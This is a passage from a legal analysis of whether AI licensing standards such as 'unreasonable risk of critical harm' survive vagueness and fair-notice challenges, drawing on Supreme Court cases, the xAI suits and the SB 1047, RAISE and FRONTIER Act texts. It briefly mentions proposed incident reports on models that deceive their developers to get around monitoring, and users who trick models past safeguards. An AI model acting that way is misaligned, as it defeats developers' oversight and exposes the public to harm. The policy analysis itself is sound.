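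Scalia, again writing for the Court, held the clause void because it combined uncertainty about how to estimate the risk with uncertainty about how much risk was too much. The government warned that this would endanger dozens of laws that use phrases like "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia answered that almost all of them apply to what a particular person did on a particular occasion, and that the Court did not generally doubt that such laws were valid.

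This passage helps an AI regulator a great deal, because an agency reviewing a license application would examine an actual model, with its own test results and safeguards, instead of imagining a typical one. The comparison is imperfect because Scalia was discussing conduct that had already happened, while the harm from a model lies in the future and depends on strangers who may try to misuse it. An agency that refused a license based on what "models of this class" can usually do, without testing the model under review, would move back toward the method that failed in *Johnson*.

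### Severe civil penalties

Three years later, the Court applied *Johnson* outside criminal sentencing. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, after two burglary convictions. The statute allowed this if burglary by its nature carried a "substantial risk" that the offender would use physical force, and judges again had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime to decide. The Court held the statute void for vagueness by five votes to four. The government had asked for the more lenient civil test, but Justice Kagan and three colleagues refused because deportation is so severe, relying on a 1951 precedent that had treated it that way.

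Justice Gorsuch supplied the fifth vote but did not think the strict test should be reserved for deportation. He wrote that civil penalties now include ruinous fines and the loss of homes and careers, and are often harsher than criminal ones. He saw no good reason why Congress should have to write more clearly to deport someone than to take away a business license that supports a family. If courts adopted his view, they would probably apply the strict test to AI safety rules enforced by large fines or the revocation of a developer's license.

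No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion. Kagan's group confined its reasoning to deportation and did not change the lenient vagueness standard for most civil penalties. Justice Thomas, in dissent, doubted that the original meaning of the due process clause allowed courts to strike down laws for vagueness, and Chief Justice Roberts thought the statute clear enough even by the standard for criminal laws. One could also answer Gorsuch that severity depends on who bears the penalty. A $30 million fine would destroy most businesses, but a leading AI company could pay it out of a few days' revenue and would be hurt much more by losing its main product.

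Gorsuch has the better argument in principle, since whether a penalty is called civil or criminal has little to do with how severe it is. But the dispute matters less for AI licensing than one might expect, because a strict test would make a court examine an open-ended condition more closely without necessarily defeating it. The Supreme Court upheld the criminal law in *Petrillo*, and it upheld the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* under a test suited to criminal laws. In *Johnson*, it expressed no general doubt about criminal laws that apply a risk standard to real conduct.

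### Facial and as-applied challenges

A developer can bring a facial challenge, claiming that a vague condition is invalid in general, or an as-applied challenge, claiming only that the condition gave no fair notice about the developer's own conduct. A successful facial challenge removes the condition for everyone, while a successful as-applied challenge cancels only that developer's penalty. The condition then stays in force, and the dispute may help put other companies on notice.

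Facial challenges to business regulation are very hard to win. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hoffman Estates* that the challenger must show that the law is vague in all of its applications, unless the law reaches constitutionally protected conduct. Flipside, the shop that challenged the village's law, failed because it admitted selling roach clips, which the guidelines listed by name. It had also displayed books such as *The Pleasures of Cocaine* next to its pipes. The lower court had worried about a shop that sold paper clips beside copies of *Rolling Stone*, but Flipside could not base its challenge on that hypothetical case.

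The same rule defeats most vagueness challenges by people whose conduct a law clearly covers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government listed the group as a terrorist organization, and federal law made it a crime to give such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". An appeals court found these terms vague because they could cover many kinds of protected speech. The Supreme Court reversed because the activists' plan was plainly training. It held that someone whose own speech a law clearly forbids cannot win by pointing to unclear cases involving other people, even if a stricter vagueness test applies.

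If a developer's own tests showed that a model gave detailed, reliable help with nerve agents, and the developer released it without safeguards, it would be in the activists' position. It could not defend itself by describing a harder case, such as a company with mixed test results and strong safeguards. That company could make the argument for itself.

*Johnson* cast doubt on part of this. Scalia wrote that the Court's holdings contradicted the theory that a vague law is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. One of his examples was *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), which struck down a criminal ban on charging "unjust or unreasonable" prices for necessities, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously have been unreasonable. A trade group challenging an open-ended AI license condition would quote this passage. The government would answer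 that *Johnson* and *Cohen* were criminal cases and that the Court did not overrule *Hoffman Estates*. *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) supports the government's distinction. The plurality struck down a criminal ordinance against loitering with gang members and contrasted it with a law that "simply regulates business behavior" and requires knowledge.

A developer therefore usually has a better chance of winning if it waits for a decision about its own model. It can then show the agency's reasons, its own questions and the answers it got, and perhaps that the agency approved a rival with similar results. But while it waits, it must either hold back the model or risk a penalty. A developer that sues before such a decision needs to do so promptly. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that create realistic nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per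 violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge denied a preliminary injunction (a temporary order against enforcement) in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed. The suit raised free speech claims, but the judge did not discuss whether they were likely to succeed.

### Whether releasing a model counts as speech

In Hoffman Estates, the U.S. Supreme Court called a law's threat to constitutional rights "perhaps the most important factor" in how clear the law must be. If releasing a model is speech under the First Amendment, an open-ended condition would lose much of the leniency that courts give business regulation.

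xAI (2026) makes the broad argument for protection in its complaint against a Colorado law on AI discrimination. It contends that every choice it makes in developing its Grok models is expressive, because the choices reflect its views about truth and candor. It compares itself to video game designers and to social media companies that select what users see, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. It adds that Grok's answers communicate ideas as books do, and that users have a right to receive them even if the system that wrote them has no rights of its own. For this it relies on a 1965 decision protecting Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

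Each step has good replies. In the 2024 social media case *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Barrett wrote in a concurrence that the link to a human speaker may weaken when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer's views about candor have little to do with whether its model can help someone culture a pathogen.

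Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that others need to run a copy, raise a separate problem. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption source code online despite export licensing rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects such code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It applied a less demanding form of review because the order targeted what the program did. Weights look more like the DVD program than the professor's code, because although researchers study them, hardly anyone reads them to learn what the developer thinks.

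An agency could defend a condition aimed at weapons and cyberattacks on the same ground as the order in *Corley*, although a court might still demand more clarity than it would from an ordinary safety rule. The defense would be weaker if the agency could also refuse to license a model because it was persuasive, biased or likely to spread falsehoods, since officials would then be judging what the model told people.

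A license that did restrict speech would also face a stricter rule than the vagueness test. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor grant permits for newspaper boxes on whatever terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court let the newspaper challenge the ordinance on its face without first applying for a permit, and held that the ordinance gave the mayor too much discretion over expression. The Court distinguished such licenses from general ones, such as building permits, that have little to do with speech. An open-ended AI license condition would be at serious risk of being struck down if judges saw a model license as closer to the newspaper permit than to a building permit.

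### Vagueness suits against AI laws

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI so far. The most direct ruling came in March 2026 and concerned California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve listed topics, such as sources, size and copyright status. xAI asked a federal court in Los Angeles to block the law. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his order.

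Bernal thought "high-level summary" might not be very clear alone, but the list that followed clarified it. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but Bernal noted that the company had used the word easily throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that it was ambiguous in the industry. xAI also complained that the list was incomplete, so the company could not tell what else it had to disclose. Bernal replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent a law can be clear without listing any factors, so an incomplete list was probably enough.

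Other questions needed more evidence, including whether data used in "training" differs from data used in "development". Bernal declined to decide whether the law covered systems that a developer had licensed or adapted from others, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. xAI (2026) had described the law in its motion as vague on its face, but Bernal treated the challenge as one to how the law applied to xAI, so the company could not rely on problems that only other developers might have.

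The reasoning about open lists would help an AI regulator whose statute named several factors and allowed others. But the ruling is preliminary, and the law requires much less of a company than a safety condition would. A developer can describe its training data without meeting any threshold, while a license applicant has to satisfy a regulator's judgment about risk.

On free speech, Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates only commercial speech, because it gives customers information for choosing a product. He saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win on this claim. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California described the disclosures in its brief as "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting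 brief, filed in July, in favor of relaxed review for transparency laws. A decision adopting these arguments would not settle whether a model is itself speech.

Colorado's law came closer to an open-ended safety standard. SB 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. xAI sued in April 2026. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI called the law vague because it did not adequately define essential terms, and argued that giving the attorney general sole power to enforce it invited arbitrary enforcement. In a separate claim about interstate commerce, xAI argued that efforts to rebalance a model have no logical end point, so a developer cannot tell when it has taken reasonable care.

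The complaint about missing definitions was only partly convincing, because the law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which pointed to existing discrimination law. The objection about the end point was stronger, because researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure fairness and the statute did not choose among them. However, the attorney general had power to issue rules, and after Hoffman Estates a court would probably have considered how far those rules fixed the problem.

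No court has ruled on these arguments. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, but on equal protection grounds. The parties then agreed to suspend enforcement, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists no ruling on the constitutional claims as of its mid-November update. xAI does not have to request an injunction until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The argument about reasonable care may be moot by then because, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the state has replaced the law with a narrower one that omits the duty of reasonable care and is due to take effect in January 2027.

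## Whether "unreasonable risk of critical harm" is precise enough

The phrase has four parts: a harm, a causal link between the model and the harm, a probability, and a judgment that the risk is "unreasonable". Legislators have mostly set numerical thresholds for the harm and left the other three parts to whoever applies the law. A developer could therefore know exactly which harms count and still not know whether it may release its model.

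### The harm

Under the original RAISE Act, an attack was a critical harm if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damages. SB 1047's term "mass casualties" was less precise, but it would clearly have covered a successful nerve agent attack in a subway.

Even exact figures can leave it unclear which harms count. A month of linked cyberattacks could count as one incident or thirty, and a bad headline can cut a company's market value by $1 billion in minutes. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) addresses both problems by counting only harm from a "single incident" (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and excluding falls in share value.

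A developer cannot know how many victims a future attack would have, but under *Williams* this difficulty of proof does not make the law vague.

### The causal link

SB 1047 covered models that would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The word "materially" creates most of the uncertainty. Suppose a model helps a trained chemist fix a failing synthesis and shortens the work from twelve months to nine. Whether that help is material depends on what the chemist could have done without the model, and on how much extra help is too much.

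Drafters have specified what a model's risk should be compared against better than how much risk is unreasonable. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. The FRONTIER Act similarly excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not invoke that exclusion on the ground that a rival's model already gives the same answers. However, the same bill counts help with weapons only if the assistance "is not publicly available", and a rival's public chatbot arguably makes it available. The two provisions support different results, and a developer releasing the second dangerous model on the market would want to know which one controls.

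Neither bill states how much help is material, but courts have defined similar words before. Vehicle makers must recall a part after a "significant" number of failures, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that this means any number that is more than trivial. If a court read "materially" the same way, developers would understand the word, but it would exclude very little. Almost any capable model gives some attacker a little help, so the court would have to use the probability and the word "unreasonable" to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

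A developer would also cite a recent Ninth Circuit decision on California's online privacy law for children. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, reports that the court found "materially detrimental", "best interests" and "well-being" unconstitutionally vague. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) more cautiously describes the law's limits on data use and manipulative design as likely vague. The decision is a weak precedent against "materially enable". People disagree about what is good for a child, so "materially detrimental" leaves both the amount and the kind of harm uncertain, whereas the AI bills use "materially" with harms measured in deaths and dollars.

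### The probability

None of these texts gives a probability. A drafter adding one would have to specify a period, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 each year grows to almost 1 percent over ten years. The drafter would also have to say whether the figure assumes that the developer's safeguards work. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens on the company's own servers may discuss them after someone downloads a copy and spends an afternoon modifying it. SB 1047 covered derivatives of a model, so the original model's developer would have had to consider such changes.

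A condition could prohibit, for example, any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a critical harm. The requirement would be clear, but developers would have little idea whether they met it. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands of valves have failed. An estimate of how often a new model will help someone commit mass murder rests on written tests, a few laboratory trials and guesses about how many people would try. Two careful teams' estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more.

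### The negligence balance

To decide whether someone must pay for an accident they failed to prevent, courts applying negligence law compare the risk with the burden of reducing it, rather than using a fixed probability. The usual formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board to stop the barge from drifting loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

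Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to look at how far they reduce it. A safeguard is worth its cost if:

cost of safeguard < (probability without it − probability with it) × loss

Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million over a model's lifetime and guards against a $1 billion loss. The system is worth its cost only if it cuts the probability of that loss by more than 0.2 percentage points ($2 million divided by $1 billion). If it cut the probability from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, it would avoid $4 million of expected loss, and leaving it out would be negligent. If it cut the probability only to 0.4 percent, it would avoid $1 million, and the developer could reasonably spend the money elsewhere. If the model's risk were already only 0.1 percent, even a perfect system would not be worth $2 million.

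The answer also depends heavily on the size of the loss. The $1 billion in the AI bills is a minimum, and a pandemic could cost far more. If the loss were $100 billion, the same system would be worth buying if it cut the probability by slightly over 0.002 percentage points. The calculation also has to put a dollar value on deaths. Federal agencies commonly use a little over $10 million per life in their cost-benefit studies, so the RAISE Act's 100 deaths would be valued at slightly more than its $1 billion minimum.

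### Meaning or fact

If everyone accepts the negligence formula, most remaining arguments are about facts, such as how likely an attack is and how well a safeguard works. Experts can testify about these facts, and a government that wants to impose a fine has to prove them. But a developer cannot tell from the phrase "unreasonable risk" that this formula applies.

Suppose a model has $5 billion of expected benefits and a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. Its developer left out a $2 million monitoring system that would have cut that chance to 0.1 percent. Under the negligence formula, the risk is unreasonable because the developer saved $2 million and exposed the public to $4 million of avoidable expected loss. But a court could instead compare the model's total benefits with its total risk, and find the risk reasonable because the expected loss is $5 million and the benefits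 are $5 billion. Or it could decide that some risks are too high whatever the benefits, but it would then have to choose a ceiling itself, because no legislature has stated one.

The developer and the agency could agree on every number in this example and still disagree about whether the release was lawful. They would be disputing what the law means, which is the kind of uncertainty the vagueness doctrine addresses.

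That uncertainty probably would not make the phrase void, because *Johnson* did not cast doubt on laws that apply risk standards to real conduct. A court could also adopt the negligence reading, which has the longest history. The fair notice problem is more serious. A developer that honestly compared total benefits with total risk would have a good argument against a fine if the agency had never said that it used a different test. The agency could prevent that argument by stating its test in a sentence or two beforehand.

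### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. Developers would therefore know that benefits count, a question SB 1047 and the RAISE Act left open.

They would not know whose benefits count, or how to value them. An assessor could count only what customers would pay for the model, or also include medicines that scientists might discover with it years later. The definition is also lenient if read literally. The model in the example would pass without the $2 million monitoring system, because its benefits are a thousand times its expected harm. A very useful model could pass without even cheap safeguards. The drafters made the comparison somewhat clearer, but they dropped the part of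 negligence law that makes companies take inexpensive precautions.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license assessors rather than developers. These assessors, called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), are private bodies that developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety framework, governance and safeguards achieve acceptable mitigation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Trahan's office wrote for the bill's sponsors calls the definition "the benchmark for IVO assessment".

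To get a license, an assessor would submit a plan that describes its benchmarks, metrics and methods. Before granting the license, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the assessor verifies reach acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if models that the assessor had verified fell short. An assessor could avoid revocation by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to carry out the remedy caused the shortfall.

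The approved plan would give an assessor much better notice than the definition alone, because the assessor would know which methods the government had accepted. But following the plan would not fully protect the assessor, because a shortfall in the models is a separate ground for revocation from failure to follow the plan. An assessor could use every approved method, conclude that a model's benefits outweighed its risks, and lose its license because the Under Secretary valued the benefits differently. Revocation on that ground would look like a sanction for past work, so the assessor could invoke the fair notice rule. Federal law requires a written warning before most revocations, but the warning would not help much, since the assessor could not redo an assessment of a model already in use.

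The definition would pose less danger to developers because the bill's list of violations does not include failing to achieve acceptable mitigation. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or respond to its findings. However, regulations could require some corrective action, and the bill has separate emergency powers for imminent risks.

The table compares the three texts.

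| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Mass casualties", at least $500 million of damage in some cases, or comparable harm | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Causal link | "Cause or materially enable" | If another person did the harm: substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable | "Materially contribute" |
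| Probability | No figure | No figure | "Foreseeable and material", with no figure |
| Do benefits count? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Who can be penalized for failing the risk standard? | The developer | The developer | The assessor, through its license |

### Recognized hazards at work

American safety law has used broad duties like these for decades, and courts have usually upheld them. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Congress wrote this "general duty" for dangers that no specific regulation covers yet. A regulator of new AI models would often face such dangers too.

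The D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) arose from the death of Dawn Brancheau, a trainer who drowned after a killer whale named Tilikum pulled her into the pool during a 2010 show at a theme park in Orlando. No regulation covered work with killer whales. The government cited SeaWorld under the general duty and proposed that trainers stay behind barriers or use equally protective measures. SeaWorld argued that the duty was unconstitutionally vague as applied because the company had no fair notice that it had to take such steps.

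The court disagreed by two votes to one. To prove a violation, the government must show four things:

- a condition at the workplace presented a hazard
- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard
- the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm
- a feasible measure would have eliminated or materially reduced it

To avoid notice problems, courts had also narrowed the duty. Some applied it only to preventable hazards, and others only where a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the proposed measure was required.

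Whether SeaWorld recognized the hazard was a question of fact, and its own records showed that it did. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991. SeaWorld did not let trainers swim with him, and it kept guests and other staff several feet away. Its incident reports described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, sometimes without warning. After an attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park, California inspectors did not cite the company, but they warned that only ending work in the water could guarantee trainers' safety. SeaWorld had suspended swimming with the whales after some earlier incidents, so the court thought the company could have anticipated that the government would require similar measures.

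The lack of a specific regulation did reduce the penalty. The government had alleged a willful violation and sought a $70,000 penalty. An administrative law judge found the violation serious but not willful, noting that no specific standard covered work with killer whales and that there was no evidence of "plain indifference to employee safety". He set the fine at $7,000.

An AI developer's internal records could be used in the same way. If the developer had kept a model off its public service because the model gave reliable advice on making pathogens, it could hardly claim surprise when an agency called that ability a hazard. A judge could also narrow "unreasonable risk", as courts narrowed the general duty, to cover only safeguards that a prudent developer would have known were necessary. This would remove much of the notice problem, but the agency could not then demand a precaution that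 nobody in the industry had considered.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He compared the whale show with football, stock car racing and other entertainments whose participants knowingly accept serious danger, and asked who should decide that such a risk is too high. That objection has less force for AI, since the victims of a chemical attack would not have accepted the risk. But part of the majority's reasoning was that barriers would leave SeaWorld's business essentially intact. A developer could argue that its case is different if drug companies buy its model for the same chemistry knowledge that makes it dangerous.

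### Truck wheels and foreseeable misuse

The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 was meant to protect the public from "unreasonable risk of accidents", and it required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the first appellate decision on that requirement, Judge Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit wrote that Congress had deliberately chosen "unreasonable" to signal a "commonsense" balancing of safety benefits and economic cost. He was interpreting one statute's history, but his opinion gives a court good reason to read the same word in an AI license condition as calling for the balancing used in negligence law.

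GM had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel that sometimes failed suddenly. According to a memo from the Center for Auto Safety, GM agreed that the exploding wheels created an unreasonable risk but would not admit they were defective. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with campers. The government offered sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 wheel failures, and a lower court ruled in the government's favor without a trial.

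The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling but rejected GM's main argument. It held that the wheels were defective if a significant number failed in normal operation, which included foreseeable abuse by owners. GM's own lawyer had said that everybody knew people sometimes overloaded trucks. GM could avoid responsibility only by proving that gross and unforeseeable abuse had caused the failures. Some of the owners' statements described very heavy loads, so GM was entitled to a trial on that point. The court also held that GM's letters to owners about the dangers of overloading were no defense, because GM did not admit in them that the wheels had a defect.

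Treating misuse this way would help clarify "materially enable". AI developers know that some users will try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, just as GM knew that some owners would overload their trucks. Under a similar rule, a developer would be responsible for attacks that used well-known tricks, but it could defend itself if the attacker used a method nobody could reasonably have predicted. Terms of service that forbid weapons work would probably protect a developer no better than GM's letters protected GM.

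Because GM had conceded that the wheels were dangerous enough, the 1975 court did not have to decide how much risk is unreasonable. GM contested the point in a later case about carburetors, but the D.C. Circuit applied the same commonsense approach and rejected its argument. In another *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, decided in 1977, the majority held that the government should have won without a trial on whether a defect was related to safety. Judges seem to have had little trouble applying "unreasonable" to cars, but the danger of a wheel coming apart on a highway is easy to understand.

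### The dehumidifier prosecution

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product "creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". A knowing and willful violation of this duty is a crime, and an executive can go to prison for it.

The first executives convicted under it were Simon Chu and Charley Loh, part owners of Gree USA, which sold Chinese-made dehumidifiers. According to a statement of facts filed in the companies' criminal case, Gree (2021), the chief executive learned of the fires in July 2012, when he saw a video. Retail Consumer Products Law (2025) reports that Chu had the plastic tested the next month, and that it burned. The government alleged that the two men kept selling the machines until April 2013. They gave the commission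 no information until March 2013, and even then did not mention the defects. The machines were eventually linked to more than 450 fires and $19 million in property damage.

Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) reports that the Gree companies paid a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 and $91 million in a criminal settlement in 2021. In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to obstruct the commission, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Cooley (2025) reported in July that both had appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

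The convictions show that prosecutors can enforce an "unreasonable risk" duty with prison sentences, but three features made this case easier than an AI case would be. The government had to prove that the men acted knowingly and willfully, which protected anyone who had honestly misjudged a risk. The facts were also far from borderline, since the machines were catching fire in people's homes. And a company that is unsure can comply by filing a report, for which the commission normally allows ten working days to investigate and then 24 hours to report. A developer facing a release ban has no similarly easy way to be sure of complying, because the cautious choice is to withhold the model.

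Civil cases under the same law have also involved long records of complaints. In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found Spectrum liable without a trial after a subsidiary had received about 1,600 reports from consumers about its coffee carafes.

### Accident records and industry custom

In all of these cases, the government could point to past accidents. SeaWorld's file of incidents showed that trainers were in danger, a statistician could count the wheel failures, and Gree's executives could tell from the fires that they had something to report. Courts could use these accidents to judge a probability that the statutes did not specify, and the companies had warning before they were penalized.

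No regulator has a record of 436 catastrophes caused by AI models, and a license would be meant to prevent such catastrophes. The nearest substitute is a record of near misses. State laws already require, or soon will require, large developers to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal record of events such as stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. Such reports could show that a particular safeguard often fails, but estimating the probability that 50 people will die because of stolen model weights would require much more inference.

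The reports would also do little to put other developers on notice. The bill makes them confidential, and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress, starting in January 2028, would contain only anonymized, aggregated information. A developer might learn that the industry had twelve incidents without learning which safeguards failed. SeaWorld, by contrast, had written the incident reports that the government used against it.

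Industry custom is a more promising source. Developers have begun to publish safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to explain how it uses widely accepted practices. If nearly every developer tested its models for help with biological weapons before release, a company that skipped the test would struggle to argue that its risk was reasonable. Custom offers much less guidance on which test results make a risk unreasonable, especially when there are so few companies and each can revise its own framework.

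Following industry custom would not always protect a company, either. The California inspectors who warned SeaWorld also wrote that it followed industry standards and was a recognized leader in training killer whales. The federal government still won its case after Brancheau's death, because SeaWorld's own experience showed that those standards did not keep trainers safe. Following industry standards might likewise not protect an AI company if its own tests revealed a danger that the rest of the industry had missed.

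### The industry critique

Martin Ebers, a law professor, attacked the phrase most directly in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze*, an essay about the original RAISE Act on a technology trade group's site, the Disruptive Competition Project. He argued that the concept of a "risk of critical harm" was flawed because people can use a frontier model for almost anything. At release, he wrote, the model's risks are "largely speculative, diffuse, and unmeasurable". He also objected that the bill had no meaningful criteria for when such a risk exists or which safeguards are appropriate. He thought companies that modify and deploy models should share the responsibility because they know more about how people will use them.

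The argument about unpredictable uses goes too far. GM did not control its customers either, but it still had to allow for the overloading it could foresee. Ebers himself supports baseline duties for developers, including red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and filters that stop the model from helping people build bombs. He therefore accepts that developers can predict some misuse and know some ways to prevent it. Companies that modify a model may understand its uses better, but often only the original developer can test it before anyone else has a copy.

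His complaint about missing criteria is much stronger, because AI has no accident records like the ones that settled such questions for wheels and dehumidifiers.

Replacing the phrase with numbers would make the condition clearer but tie it less directly to danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses which models a law should cover, but much of its reasoning also applies to release standards. It warns that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires and others break it by accident. A limit on training compute avoids that uncertainty, but compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, and capability only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. The paper describes a compromise in which the legislature writes a broad definition and an agency adds a detailed one that the agency can update.

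Under that approach, a legislature could keep the phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm" while the agency explained how it weighs benefits, what it compares a model's help with, the period over which it measures risk, and which safeguards it expects. Developers would still have to estimate small probabilities from thin evidence, but they would know what to estimate and why it mattered.

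## Finding notice in regulations, guidance and warnings

A license condition can survive a vagueness challenge and still be unenforceable against a developer that could not have discovered the agency's interpretation in time. Courts look beyond the condition to related rules, guidance, letters and anything else the developer could have consulted to decide whether it could have discovered that interpretation. They usually start with the test from General Electric's dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over a $25,000 fine.

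### GE's recycled solvent

GE ran a shop in Chamblee, Georgia, that took large electric transformers out of service. The transformers contained fluid full of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals that persist in the environment for a long time. EPA's rules let GE put a transformer in a chemical waste landfill after draining the fluid and rinsing the inside with a solvent, but required it to incinerate the contaminated liquids. At first GE burned all of them. In March 1987 it began distilling the dirty solvent, freon. About 90 percent boiled off and condensed into nearly clean freon, which GE used to rinse other transformers. It immediately incinerated the other 10 percent, which held almost all of the PCBs.

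EPA read its rules to require GE to burn all the dirty solvent immediately. It fined GE for distilling the solvent first, even though it did not accuse the company of spilling or mislabeling anything and an administrative law judge found that distillation reduced the amount of contaminated material. EPA also found GE liable for distilling at six other sites, but suspended those fines until the court ruled.

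The D.C. Circuit first considered whether EPA's reading was permissible. Judges at the time accepted an agency's interpretation of its own regulations unless it was plainly wrong. The rules defined "disposal" broadly enough to cover distillation and did not list distillation as an approved method. GE's reading was also reasonable, but the court left the choice to the agency that Congress had put in charge of toxic waste. The case would have ended there if EPA had only told GE to comply from then on. But EPA had fined GE, so the court then considered whether GE could have known what the rules required.

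### Why GE could not have known

GE's best evidence was a rule that appeared to allow what it had done. One section of the regulations let companies process PCBs "for purposes of disposal", and GE thought this covered distillation. EPA replied that the section was only an exception to its rules on using PCBs, so any such process still had to satisfy the disposal rules. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a possible reading but pointed out that it left the section with no function except to mislead. EPA's position also seemed to leave companies without permission to store drained fluid or drive it to an incinerator. EPA argued for the first time on appeal that its disposal rules implicitly allowed those steps.

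EPA's own staff had trouble with the rules. In 1984, one regional office concluded that companies could distill PCB materials without further approval. The court accepted that the office was wrong, but it doubted that rules could give fair notice when EPA's own offices disagreed about them. EPA also relied on the wrong subsection in its complaint, its internal appeal decision and its brief to the court. GE's lawyers did not notice the error until their reply brief.

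EPA also changed its account of what GE had done wrong. It first accused the company of distilling without a permit, and the administrative law judge agreed. EPA's appeals board then decided that the permit provisions were irrelevant but upheld the fine because distillation was not an approved method of disposal.

EPA argued that three documents had warned GE anyway. A 1983 policy statement required approval for activities that began a disposal process, but it also let companies separate PCBs from liquids without approval if they kept treating the liquids as fully contaminated, as GE did. In 1986 GE had obtained a permit for a different process that included distillation, but this did not show that GE knew distillation alone required a permit. In an April 1987 letter, EPA told GE that distillation might require a permit and asked for more information. EPA did not say definitely that GE needed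 a permit until October 1, after GE had stopped distilling.

### The test and the remedy

The court took its test from *Diamond Roofing v. OSHRC* (1976), a Fifth Circuit decision about workplace safety. An agency has given fair notice if a party acting in good faith could read the regulations and the agency's other public statements and identify with "ascertainable certainty" the standards it has to meet. The party does not need to have actually known those standards.

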